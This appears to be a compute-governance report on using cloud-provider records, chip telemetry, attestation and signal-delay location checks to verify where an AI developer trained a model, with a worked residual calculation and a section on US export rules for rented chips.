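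Providers keep some of these records much longer than others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could do for AI regulators, found that providers set retention periods according to how sensitive a record is and what they need it for. The periods below are rough expectations based on that finding.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | What it exposes |
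|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and order form | Both parties, sometimes their lenders | Years after the contract ends | Prices and expansion plans |
| Identity and owner | Provider | The life of the account and some years after | Shareholders and personal documents |
| Invoices and payments | Both parties, banks, auditors | Several years | Spending, sometimes by project |
| Hardware register and import papers | Chip owner, data center, importer, customs | As long as the chips are in use, often longer | Suppliers and the layout of the site |
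| Assignment logs | Provider | Months to years | Who else rents there |
| Job-scheduler logs | Whoever runs the scheduler, often the developer | Until someone deletes them | Staff names, project names and failed runs |
| Telemetry | Provider, developer or both | Days to months in full detail | Efficiency, possibly the model's design |
| Transfer records | Provider, developer, network operators | Weeks to months, with totals in old bills | Size of the dataset and the model |
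| Checkpoints and their fingerprints | Developer | Checkpoints until it needs the space, fingerprints indefinitely | Checkpoints contain the model itself, fingerprints almost nothing |

### Contracts, owners and invoices

An order form lists the type and number of chips, the site, the price and the dates. This is evidence of what the provider promised, which may differ from what it delivered. Tencent reportedly signed a lease for about 100,000 chips at Oracle's sites and may never have used any of them.

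The company that signs the contract may not be the developer either. Tencent reportedly gets its Japanese chips through a Tokyo intermediary, so the chip owner's contract may not mention Tencent. The verifier therefore also needs the provider's customer file. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already collect names, identity documents, bank details and the internet addresses from which customers log in. Customers can fake much of this, but few rent enough chips to train a large model, so a provider can investigate each of those thoroughly. Banks do the same with risky clients and sometimes commission an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owner. Since November 2026, the US government has also expected exporters to keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers' owners (National Law Review, 2026).

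Invoices are more useful than contracts because they cover what the customer actually received, or at least what it paid for. An open format for them exists, FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), and Microsoft offers its cloud customers a usage file in that format. So does the neocloud Nebius. According to Nebius' *FOCUS fields*, its guide to the export, a line in the file can include:

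- the billing account and the project
- the region
- the identifier of the rented resource
- the metered quantity
- the start and end of the period
- whether the charge is for used or unused capacity that the customer had committed to buy

That last field matters a lot for long leases. A developer that has reserved 10,000 chips pays for all of them even if half sit idle, so a verifier who looked only at the total payment would estimate twice the work the rental could have done. The file can also contain corrections to earlier months, so the verifier should wait for those before adding up the whole period.

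The Nebius export has no field for a chip's serial number, the customer's ultimate owner or the kind of work the chips did. It gives the region as a code such as "eu-north1", not a street address, and both the region and the resource identifier can be blank. Customers can attach their own labels to resources, but a label reading "pretraining" is only the customer's claim about the work.

Heim and colleagues report that providers bill on-demand machines by periods ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved machines by periods ranging from days to months. Most of the large Chinese rentals are long reservations, so their invoices may contain little more than a monthly total. But Heim and colleagues consider the billed configuration and hours "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. These figures give a good upper limit on how much computing the customer could have used.

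### Machines and the jobs that ran on them

The hardware register, the data center's inventory, should list every server and chip by serial number, with its position in the building and the dates it arrived, broke down or left. The verifier can use import papers to confirm that the chips entered the country, and visit the data center to confirm that they are still there. The verifier should check removals especially closely, because the provider may have replaced a faulty chip or shipped a working one to Shanghai.

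The monthly reports that the new US rule requires for some exports are less precise. According to National Law Review, they include the product, quantity, TPP and destination but no serial numbers. They could show that 10,000 H100s went to Malaysia, but a verifier could not use them to recognize one of those H100s in China.

The verifier needs the provider's assignment logs to connect the inventory with a customer. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedure for allocating and metering machines, though every provider must have internal systems that do it. A usable log would show which physical servers a customer had, for what period, and how they were connected. The connections matter because ten thousand chips in one tightly linked cluster can train a large model together, but would be much less useful if scattered across unconnected data halls.

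An assignment log ends when the customer takes over, and the job-scheduler log records what the customer then ran. A scheduler is a program that queues jobs and gives each one a set of machines. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the accounting command in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, describes the records Slurm keeps. They include each job's user and account, the list of servers, the resources the job received, its start, end and elapsed times, and, on some systems, its energy use. The command can also print the script that launched the job if the administrator has enabled this.

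Chip-days are easy to calculate from this. A job that held 1,250 eight-chip servers for six and a half days used 65,000 chip-days.

However, auditors who rely on the default settings could undercount a rental. Long training runs often stop when hardware fails, and the scheduler may put the job back in the queue under the same number. SchedMD explains that the command then shows only the most recent record unless the user asks for duplicates. If a run used 10,000 chips for 60 days, crashed, and ran for another 30, the default listing would show 300,000 chip-days instead of 900,000, omitting two thirds of an honestly reported rental.

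The scheduler's log is one of the most informative records. But a developer that rents bare machines usually installs its own scheduler, so it can easily edit the log, and the provider may have no copy.

### Training or serving users?

Developers use long leases for both training and inference, so the verifier has to separate the two.

Inference needs only forward passes, and the amount of it rises and falls with demand. Training also needs backward passes and weight updates. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little internet traffic.

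Whether a provider can see these differences depends on what it records. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, though they are technically able to. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect measurements of clusters and servers to keep the service running well. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a rented training platform as a black box to its provider, and presents a way to identify the jobs running on it from network traffic. During training, a chip exchanges data only with other chips in the same job, so the method takes about a minute of traffic and puts any two chips that communicate into the same group, until each group corresponds to one job. It misses traffic inside a server, which never reaches the network switches. A provider could use it to learn, for example, that 8,000 of a tenant's 10,000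 chips were working together, without reading any of the tenant's data.

Built-in sensors can help identify what a chip is running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took once-a-second readings of nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads. It was right 98.2% of the time.

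An error rate of 2% would be worrying if each error led to an accusation, but it matters much less when the verifier is only estimating what share of a cluster's time went to training. The classifier correctly labeled 98.9% of training and incorrectly labeled 3.1% of other work as training. If two thirds of the hours went to training, its estimate would be 67.0% instead of 66.7%.

That is encouraging, but Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once. Heim and colleagues also warn that researchers mostly generate their own workloads, which are probably more uniform than those on a commercial cluster.

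The other option is to measure power from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The provider or an auditor could own the probe, so the measurement wouldn't depend on the developer's software. But Gargiulo and Kulp also cite research in which people recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals, so a developer would have good reason to object to a probe this fast.

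A slower meter, taking two readings a second, might be enough to detect training. Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and lighter communication, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this cycle even when its speed changes. With two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. However, the power data were simulated, and other loads with a similar cycle can trigger the detector. One job also accounted for 90% of the simulated site's peak power. In a Malaysian building with a dozen tenants, the verifier would need meters on the developer's own racks and an assignment log to identify those racks.

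None of this helps with a training run that finished before anyone installed the meter. A utility's billing meter typically records one value every 15 or 30 minutes, which is far too infrequent to detect the run's rhythm.

These accuracies are for developers who aren't disguising anything. The studies' adversarial tests cover developers who try to hide training, but someone who wanted to exaggerate a rental would instead make inference look like training.

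During reinforcement learning, a model's trial answers can look like answers to users if the verifier measures only power or utilization. Network records could help, because answers to users leave the data center and trial answers usually don't. The verifier also has to include the same stages of training when comparing recorded chip-days with an estimate of the model's training compute. If the estimate covers only the initial training, the verifier should exclude chip-days spent on reinforcement learning.

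### From the cluster to the released model

The records described so far could all be about a different model, because a developer with one large cluster may train several models there in a year.

Transfer and storage records would help identify which model was trained on a cluster. Providers meter data going into and out of a cluster, and they often bill for storage too. During a long run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's complete state, so that training can restart after a crash. With the usual training methods, a full checkpoint takes up roughly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would therefore repeatedly produce files of 12 to 16 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the finished weights in 16-bit format. If the storage bill for the Malaysian cluster shows this pattern and the developer then releases a trillion-parameter model,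 that model was probably trained there, although the developer may have been working on another model of the same size.

Cryptographic fingerprints of the developer's checkpoints could settle the question. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. The developer could send the provider a fingerprint each time it saves a checkpoint, and the provider would store it with the date. In a later dispute, the developer would show the checkpoints to the verifier in private. If their fingerprints match those in the provider's records, the checkpoints existed on those dates and nobody has changed them since.

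The last checkpoint rarely matches the released file exactly, because developers train the model further and convert its weights to another format before publishing it. The verifier therefore has to compare the two statistically, as *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* did with Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3.

A dated fingerprint of a checkpoint doesn't show where the model was trained. The developer could train on hidden chips in Shanghai, copy each checkpoint to Malaysia and fingerprint it there. To rule this out, the verifier needs to see that the rented chips were training at the time and that no checkpoint-sized files were arriving from outside. The memory snapshots in Shavit's scheme would provide a stronger link between the model and the rented chips.

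Providers don't collect this kind of evidence today. Heim and colleagues found that providers generally avoid looking at customers' code and data. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that could let a customer prove a fact about its workload without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for commercial-scale training.

### Working out the residual

Suppose the analysts again estimate 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model, and the developer used its 10,000 declared H100s at home only for that model for 90 days. The developer now presents invoices for another 10,000 H100s in Malaysia over the same 90 days.

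Telemetry shows that a third of the rented chip-hours went to serving users, so at 40% utilization the remaining hours could not have supplied the missing 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With only the invoices, the verifier would have accepted the rental as the explanation, because all the rented chip-hours together could have supplied 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at that utilization.

| | Chip-days | FLOP (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
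| Needed for the model | 1,755,000 | 6.00 |
| Declared chips at home | 900,000 | 3.08 |
| Rented chips, according to the invoices | 900,000 | 3.08 |
| Rented chips serving users | 300,000 | 1.03 |
| Rented chips training | 600,000 | 2.05 |
| Residual | 255,000 | 0.87 |

The residual is about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the work of some 2,800 H100s for 90 days.

The number of missing chips depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If both clusters ran at 47%, they supplied the full 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no chips are missing. At 35%, about 5,600 chips would be missing. Both utilization rates are within the usual range for large runs. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, which relies on an assumed utilization, from an empirical one, which the provider measures on the hardware. In this example, the measurement could show whether there is a small hidden cluster or no missing chips.

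The verifier can also check the developer's training log without knowing the chips' utilization. The model has 250 billion active parameters, so each token takes 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP. If the rented chips supplied 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the log should show them processing about 13.7 trillion of the 40 trillion training tokens. The chips at home would account for another 20.5 trillion, and the verifier can ask the developer which machines processed the remaining 5.8 trillion. If the log shows that the Malaysian cluster processed 19.5 trillion, the chips there were more efficient than the verifier assumed. But they would have needed a utilization of 57%, which is high enough to justify a closer look at the log.

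The calculation also counts every training hour in Malaysia toward this model. If the job log shows that 100,000 of the 600,000 chip-days went to experiments or another model, the residual rises to about 3,900 chips.

### Comparing both sides' records

Nuclear inspectors have a similar bookkeeping problem. When a plant in one country sends uranium to a plant in another, both countries report the transfer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compares the reports. The receiving plant measures the material for itself, and inspectors call any disagreement with the sender's figure a shipper/receiver difference. They also check each plant's accounts over time:

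material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The official reference for both terms is the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

The verifier would separately ask the provider, as the shipper in a rental, and the developer, as the receiver, for their records, then match them machine by machine and day by day. For example, the provider's log might show that the developer had a server from March 1 to May 29, while the developer's job log shows work on it from March 3. A two-day gap is normal, because someone had to install the software.

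For the whole cluster, the developer's total should be a little lower than the provider's. If the provider charged for 900,000 chip-days and the developer's jobs add up to 850,000, repairs and idle time could easily explain the difference. A developer total of 960,000 would be suspicious, since the developer would be claiming 60,000 chip-days on machines that the provider never assigned to it.

Matching is much more reliable when the provider and the developer cannot coordinate their answers. It also requires a list linking the provider's machine numbers to the names the developer gave those machines in its scheduler. Without that list, the verifier can compare only the totals.

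Uranium is easier to account for than computing because an inspector who doubts the paperwork can weigh the material. Once a chip-day is over, only the records and the model remain, and an inspector can't tell from the model where its developer trained it. Nuclear accounting still offers a useful way to handle discrepancies. Measurements of uranium are never perfect, so even an honest plant's accounts rarely balance exactly. Inspectors therefore compare the amount of unaccounted-for material with the expected measurement error before they suspect diversion. A residual of 2,800 chips should likewise be compared with the expected error, since a modest change in utilization could remove it.

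### The smallest set that would be enough

For a future training run, five records would cover all seven points:

- the provider's file on the customer's ultimate owner
- the hardware register, which the verifier has checked against the chips in the building
- the assignment log for the developer's machines
- telemetry that separates training from inference and gives the utilization
- the job log for the run, with dated fingerprints of its checkpoints

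The contract and invoices aren't on the list because a good assignment log has the same information in more detail. They are the best replacement if that log is missing, partly because banks and auditors have copies that neither party can secretly change.

If any of the five records were missing, the verifier would have to take someone's word for at least one of the seven points. Without the ownership file, the verifier knows only that some customer used the chips. Without the register, the machines in the assignment log could be anywhere. Without telemetry, the invoices in the example would have seemed to close a gap that was still open. The verifier also cannot rule out that the chips trained a different model without the job log and fingerprints.

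The verifier doesn't need to see everything in these records. The provider could leave out prices and the names of its other tenants, and could report telemetry as daily totals instead of raw measurements. The developer would have to show its checkpoints so that the verifier could compare them with the released weights, but the verifier could run the comparison on a computer at the developer's site and take away only the result.

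This standard is usually too high for models that are already public, because nobody collected dated fingerprints and the provider has probably deleted its detailed telemetry. The verifier may get the ownership file, the register, either an assignment log or invoices, and whatever job logs the developer saved. These records could show beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had the chips on the right dates, and they would put an upper limit on the computing it got from them. The verifier would have to rely largely on the developer's own log to estimate how much of that computing went into the model.

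### When a record is missing

A missing record makes the residual larger or less certain, but it isn't evidence of chips in China. Suppose the Malaysian provider has lost its telemetry for the last 30 of the 90 days. In the first 60 days, two thirds of the work was training, or 400,000 chip-days. If the verifier counts only what it can document, the residual rises from 2,800 chips to about 5,100, even though the developer's hardware hasn't changed. If all the work in the lost days was training, the residual would be only about 1,700. The verifier should report the range of 1,700 to 5,100 and explain that it comes from the lost data.

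Missing records are less suspicious when honest companies often lack them too. As an invented example, suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that a developer used a particular rental in Malaysia rather than undeclared domestic chips. If it trained at home, no telemetry of the run exists in Malaysia. If it rented there, suppose there is an 80% chance that the provider has since deleted the telemetry. By Bayes' rule, finding none lowers the odds of the rental only to 2.4 to 1, or its probability from 75% to 71%.

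If a verifier with full access to the provider's books has only a 5% chance of overlooking a real rental of 10,000 chips, then finding no invoice reduces the probability of the rental from 75% to 13%. The 5% figure doesn't apply if the provider refused to open its books, because the verifier hasn't searched them.

Even the 13% is correct only if the developer either rented from this provider or had hidden chips in China. The developer could also have rented from another provider, or through a subsidiary whose name the verifier didn't search for. The analysts may also have overestimated the model's training compute. To show that the chips were in China, the verifier would need evidence from China, such as serial numbers from a building there or a domestic supplier's invoice for undeclared servers.

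## How could cloud records mislead, and how can they be checked?

Cloud records can make a rental look larger or smaller than it was. A developer with hidden chips at home would want it to look larger. A developer that rented in breach of the US rule of November 2026 would prefer no record of the rental. Without that record, the residual would be too large, and hidden domestic chips would seem more likely than they are. Many errors are innocent, such as gaps left when a provider deletes logs to free disk space.

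### Hidden customers and friendly providers

The developer may have rented through a reseller, subsidiary or shell company, and Tan adds that virtual private networks can disguise where users log in from. The verifier can start at the provider and ask each company in the chain how many chip-days it bought, used, resold and left idle. If a Singapore reseller bought 900,000 chip-days, sold 600,000 to the developer and can document 150,000 for other customers, it still has to explain the remaining 150,000.

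A developer that wants the rental credited to it can show the verifier job logs that name the rented servers, which a company that only signed the contract wouldn't have. But if the developer wants to stay hidden, the verifier may be able to trace the rental only to a shell company that doesn't answer. The verifier then knows that someone used the chips but can't attribute their use to any model.

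The provider may also have a reason to support the developer's account. DayOne, for example, gets most of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance. A provider in that position would lose a lot by contradicting its customer, though this isn't evidence of dishonesty. Comparing the provider's records with the developer's won't expose a false figure that both have agreed on.

Financial auditors have the same problem when a company overstates what its customers owe it. Their solution is external confirmation, which International Standard on Auditing 505 covers:

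1. The auditor decides whom to ask and what to ask.
2. The auditor sends the request, so the company under audit can't alter it.
3. The third party replies to the auditor directly, in writing.
4. The auditor investigates any disagreement, and looks for other evidence if no reply comes.

If an auditor asks a third party to reply only if it disagrees with a figure, silence is weak evidence, because the third party may never have read the request. The third party may also confirm a figure without looking it up, so a careful auditor can leave the amount blank for it to fill in. If the company being audited refuses to let the auditor send a request, the auditor has to ask why and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud.

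For a rental in Malaysia, the verifier could ask the bank what the developer paid and whether any of it was refunded, and ask the landlord when the provider had space in the building. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data center ended its contract and gave the capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A landlord's records could disprove an invoice for computing at a site the provider had already left.

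Manufacturers can confirm the original sale but may know little about what happened to the chips afterwards. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

### Idle chips and double credit

If the provider has no telemetry showing how many reserved chips sat idle, or the verifier doesn't trust that telemetry, the verifier can use electricity consumption to set an upper limit on how much computing the chips did.

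An H100, including its share of server and cooling power, uses about 25 kilowatt-hours a day at full load, so 900,000 busy chip-days would take about 22.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Suppose the utility delivered 20 GWh to the site over the 90 days, and other tenants' chips used 10 GWh of it. The remaining 10 GWh could have supported at most 400,000 busy chip-days. The actual number is lower because idle chips also use some electricity.

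The verifier should get the meter reading from the utility and confirm the other tenants' usage with those tenants, since a provider could understate it to make the developer's share look larger. Even then, the comparison can only disprove a claim, because a cluster that used 22.5 GWh may have been serving users rather than training the model.

A developer could also credit the same chip time to two models. Suppose it rented 900,000 chip-days and attributes 600,000 to a model it released in spring and 500,000 to one it released in autumn. Each claim fits the invoice, but together they exceed it by 200,000 chip-days. The verifier can catch this by keeping one ledger for all the developer's models and assigning each server-hour to only one job. If different verifiers examine the two models, they need to share the ledger.

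Crediting the same compute to two models is sometimes legitimate. If both models were built from the same base model, which took 400,000 chip-days to train, each of them needed that work. The ledger should list the base model's training once and link both releases to it. The developer's total is then 400,000 chip-days for the base model, 200,000 more for the spring model and 100,000 more for the autumn one, or 700,000 in all, which fits the rental.

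### A run spread over several providers

Tan warns that developers can divide a training run among several data centers to obscure how much compute they use. He suggests auditing customers who exceed a certain amount of compute. Someone has to add up each customer's rentals across providers, because a customer who rents a moderate amount from each of four providers may not reach the limit at any of them.

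A developer trying to explain a mismatch has good reason to list all its providers. The verifier can then compare the developer's training log with each provider's records. For the earlier model with 250 billion active parameters, an H100 at 40% utilization processes about 23 million training tokens a day. If the log attributes 6 trillion tokens to an Indonesian site, the site should have supplied about 263,000 chip-days. If the provider's records show only 150,000 assigned to the developer, those chips would have needed 70% utilization, so some of the training probably ran on other chips.

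Network records should also show transfers between the sites. If the sites trained the model one after another, each had to send a checkpoint to the next, which would appear as a large file on the date of the handover. If they trained it at the same time, they had to exchange updates throughout the run, which would appear as regular traffic.

### Are the chips still there?

Chips may have since left the country listed in their shipping documents. Gigabyte confirmed that the servers Bloomberg traced to a Shanghai data center had first gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, a report from the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET.

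The simplest check is to visit the data center and compare serial numbers with the hardware register. The inspector should choose the servers at random and on the spot, so the provider can't prepare them. Suppose the register lists 1,250 eight-chip servers and 125 are missing. A sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing server. If only 12 are missing, the inspector has to check about 280 for a similar chance.

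Reading a server's label may not be enough to confirm which chips are inside. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, though no court has ruled on that claim. Inspectors can guard against this by switching on the sampled servers and testing their chips.

Inspectors also need access to the sites. Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not complete some inspections. Weeks earlier, he had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Without the inspection reports, outsiders can't tell which servers Nvidia counted, or when.

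#### Attestation

Attestation lets a verifier test a chip without visiting it. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public certificate. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a statement of its identity and firmware, signed with the secret key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the firmware against the manufacturer's list of approved versions.

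A valid answer, which a replica server couldn't produce, shows that a genuine chip is running unaltered firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is, who is renting it or which model it is training. It also depends on the key staying secret, and someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes recognizing the chip by its physical quirks instead, which has worked in small tests.

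#### Location from signal delay

A signed answer can also help locate a chip if the verifier measures how long it takes to arrive. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, as the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* explains, and no signal in the cable can go faster. Since the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

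Suppose a trusted server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 400 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is much less informative, because a congested network can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

Real connections are slower than this limit. If they take six times as long per kilometer, as the forum post assumes, a server must be within 100 km of a chip to get an answer in 6 milliseconds. A verifier therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centers it wants to check.

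IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, recommends delay measurements over GPS, which people can fake with about $200 of equipment. It estimates that delay measurements are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be too coarse to distinguish Johor from Singapore, but it is enough to distinguish either from Shanghai.

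IAPS also warns that a private fiber line can be faster than the verifier expects. This could fool a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one who relies only on the speed-of-light limit. A stolen key is a bigger problem, because a device in Malaysia could use it to answer the verifier in place of a chip in Shanghai.

A sudden change in a chip's usual response time could mean someone has moved it, though the network may have changed instead. Either way, an inspector would know which site to visit.

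IAPS estimates that a basic software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with Aolani's planned $2.5 billion cluster.

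Transformer describes a demonstration on H100s, but people disagree about how soon the method could be widely used. Skeptics point out that major chip redesigns usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replies that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. If he is right, a firmware update might be enough, and IAPS thinks the work could take as little as six months.

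### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centers, is the closest thing to a working system of this kind. The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program collects data on:

- power use and temperature
- utilization and memory bandwidth
- the links between chips
- faults, drivers and firmware

The program sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view its chips by site and download reports. The program can't change how a chip runs. The service also attests chips daily or on demand, but only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor H100s and H200s but can't attest them, and they make up much of the hardware that Chinese developers have rented.

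Nvidia's technical description of its location-tracking service doesn't explain how the service locates a chip. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cites a Reuters report that the service measures the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. This is reportedly about as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address.

It is less clear who gets the location data. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said customers would manage and customize the data they shared. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Operators can use the service to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will get the data at other times.

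The service was optional at first. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings an endorsement and preferred access to chips. It was unclear whether existing partners had to join too. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds outside the United States.

Nvidia has not said when that requirement starts or which chips it covers. It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Some companies may comply without a penalty. A sales executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his firm would gladly promise to install the service if that helped it get export approvals.

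Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips worldwide. Even if all were B200s and Chinese developers rented every one, that would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of what Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad.

The utilization history could show whether a reserved cluster sat idle, and Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to distinguish training from other work. But the readings don't identify the customer. A developer that rents whole servers could link the readings to itself by enrolling the servers in Nvidia's service, which is free to cloud tenants as well as owners. The developer would then have a record of its rental outside the provider's control.

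Nvidia says its chips have no built-in tracking hardware, so the service can't follow a chip after someone removes the software. A chip that stops reporting may have failed or may be on its way to China. The verifier has to compare the reports with the hardware register and send an inspector to look for chips that have stopped reporting.

### Missing logs

A provider that doesn't inspect workloads may never have kept a log of a training job. For future runs, it could record each customer's utilization and power use without reading the customer's code or data. At the end of each day, it could send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of that day's log. The provider could still delete the log later, but the outside body could use the fingerprint to detect any changes to it.

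The developer can do the same with checkpoints. It should lodge the fingerprints with an outside body as well as the provider, because a provider that sides with the developer could backdate them. After the model's release:

1. The verifier picks an interval between two fingerprints at random.
2. The developer produces the checkpoints from the start and end of the interval, and the verifier checks that they match the fingerprints.
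3. The developer repeats that part of the training, with the same data and settings, while the verifier watches.
4. The verifier checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint. Small rounding differences are normal.

Repeating one day of a 90-day training run takes about 1% of the original computing. Shavit's scheme includes a similar test. Such a test would expose a developer that had submitted fingerprints of meaningless files, but it wouldn't show where the original training took place.

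The table shows how far the verifier can rely on each check.

| Check | What it can prove | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party confirmation | A bank, landlord or utility has matching records | The third party is independent and consulted its own books | Routine in financial audits, proposed for training compute |
| Electricity comparison | The most work the chips could have done | The meter reading and chip type are right | Meters are in use, the comparison is a proposal |
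| Serial-number inspection | The sampled servers were there that day | The inspector had free access and tested the hardware | Deployed: Nvidia checks some customers' sites |
| Attestation | A genuine chip with approved firmware answered | The key is secret and the manufacturer honest | Deployed for Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Signal delay | The chip was within a certain distance | The key is secret and the timing servers trustworthy | Demonstrated on H100s; Fleet Intelligence reportedly makes a rough estimate |
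| Checkpoint fingerprints | The checkpoint existed by that date and is unchanged | An independent body recorded the date | Proposed |

### Can foreign records rule out hidden chips at home?

Good records can confirm that a developer trained its model in Malaysia, but even complete records from every foreign provider couldn't show that it has no undeclared chips in China. Ruling those out would require a search within China, where satellite images could miss smaller data centers.

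The verifier can explain the model without ruling out the existence of hidden chips. If the records show which known chips processed every training token, hidden chips had no part in the run. The verifier can also use the measured total for training compute instead of an outside estimate. But the records have to be nearly complete, because if they cover only 90% of the tokens, hidden chips may have processed the rest.

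Suppose an analyst put the chance that the developer had hidden chips at 20% before the model came out, based on what was known about smuggling, then raised it to 50% because of the unexplained mismatch. Once the developer has documented the whole training run, the mismatch is no longer evidence of hidden chips, and the estimate should return to about 20%. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the evidence of smuggling is still there.

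A skeptic could answer that the developer rented chips for the model it planned to publish and kept its hidden ones for other work. The verifier can test part of this by extending the calculation to everything the developer is known to run. If all 10,000 declared chips at home were used for training for 90 days while the developer's chatbot kept answering millions of users, other chips must have served those users, and the developer should be able to identify them. But the test wouldn't reveal hidden chips used to train a model that the developer never released.

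## Who can obtain the records?

No single government or international body can obtain all the records that would explain a mismatch. For a rental in Malaysia, the provider's logs are in Malaysia, the developer's job logs and checkpoints are probably in China, and the chip maker's sales records are in the United States. Each government can compel the companies on its own territory to hand over their records, but no treaty gives an international verifier access to any of them.

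The United States has the broadest authority, because its export rules still apply to American chips after the sale. In November 2026 it used those rules to restrict rentals to Chinese companies. The new rule also requires chip suppliers to find out who rents from the data centers they supply.

### How US law treated rented chips

For years, BIS advised that a company providing "computational capacity" wasn't exporting anything, because the user received no hardware, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, calls this guidance "widely cited". On that reading, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia.

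In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary clearly needed a license to buy H100s, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed. It was much less clear whether an independent Singapore company needed one if it planned to rent the chips to a Beijing company. The rule didn't expressly say that it did, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

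The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and limited the number of chips most countries could get. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

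At the same time, BIS warned suppliers about cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS considered such training a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers had to look into the risk, but BIS did not forbid ordinary commercial rentals.

In January 2026, BIS eased H200 exports to China by allowing case-by-case review, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries (Federal Register, 2026). ByteDance and Alibaba therefore had poor prospects when they applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own Southeast Asian data centers, though they could still rent chips from other companies.

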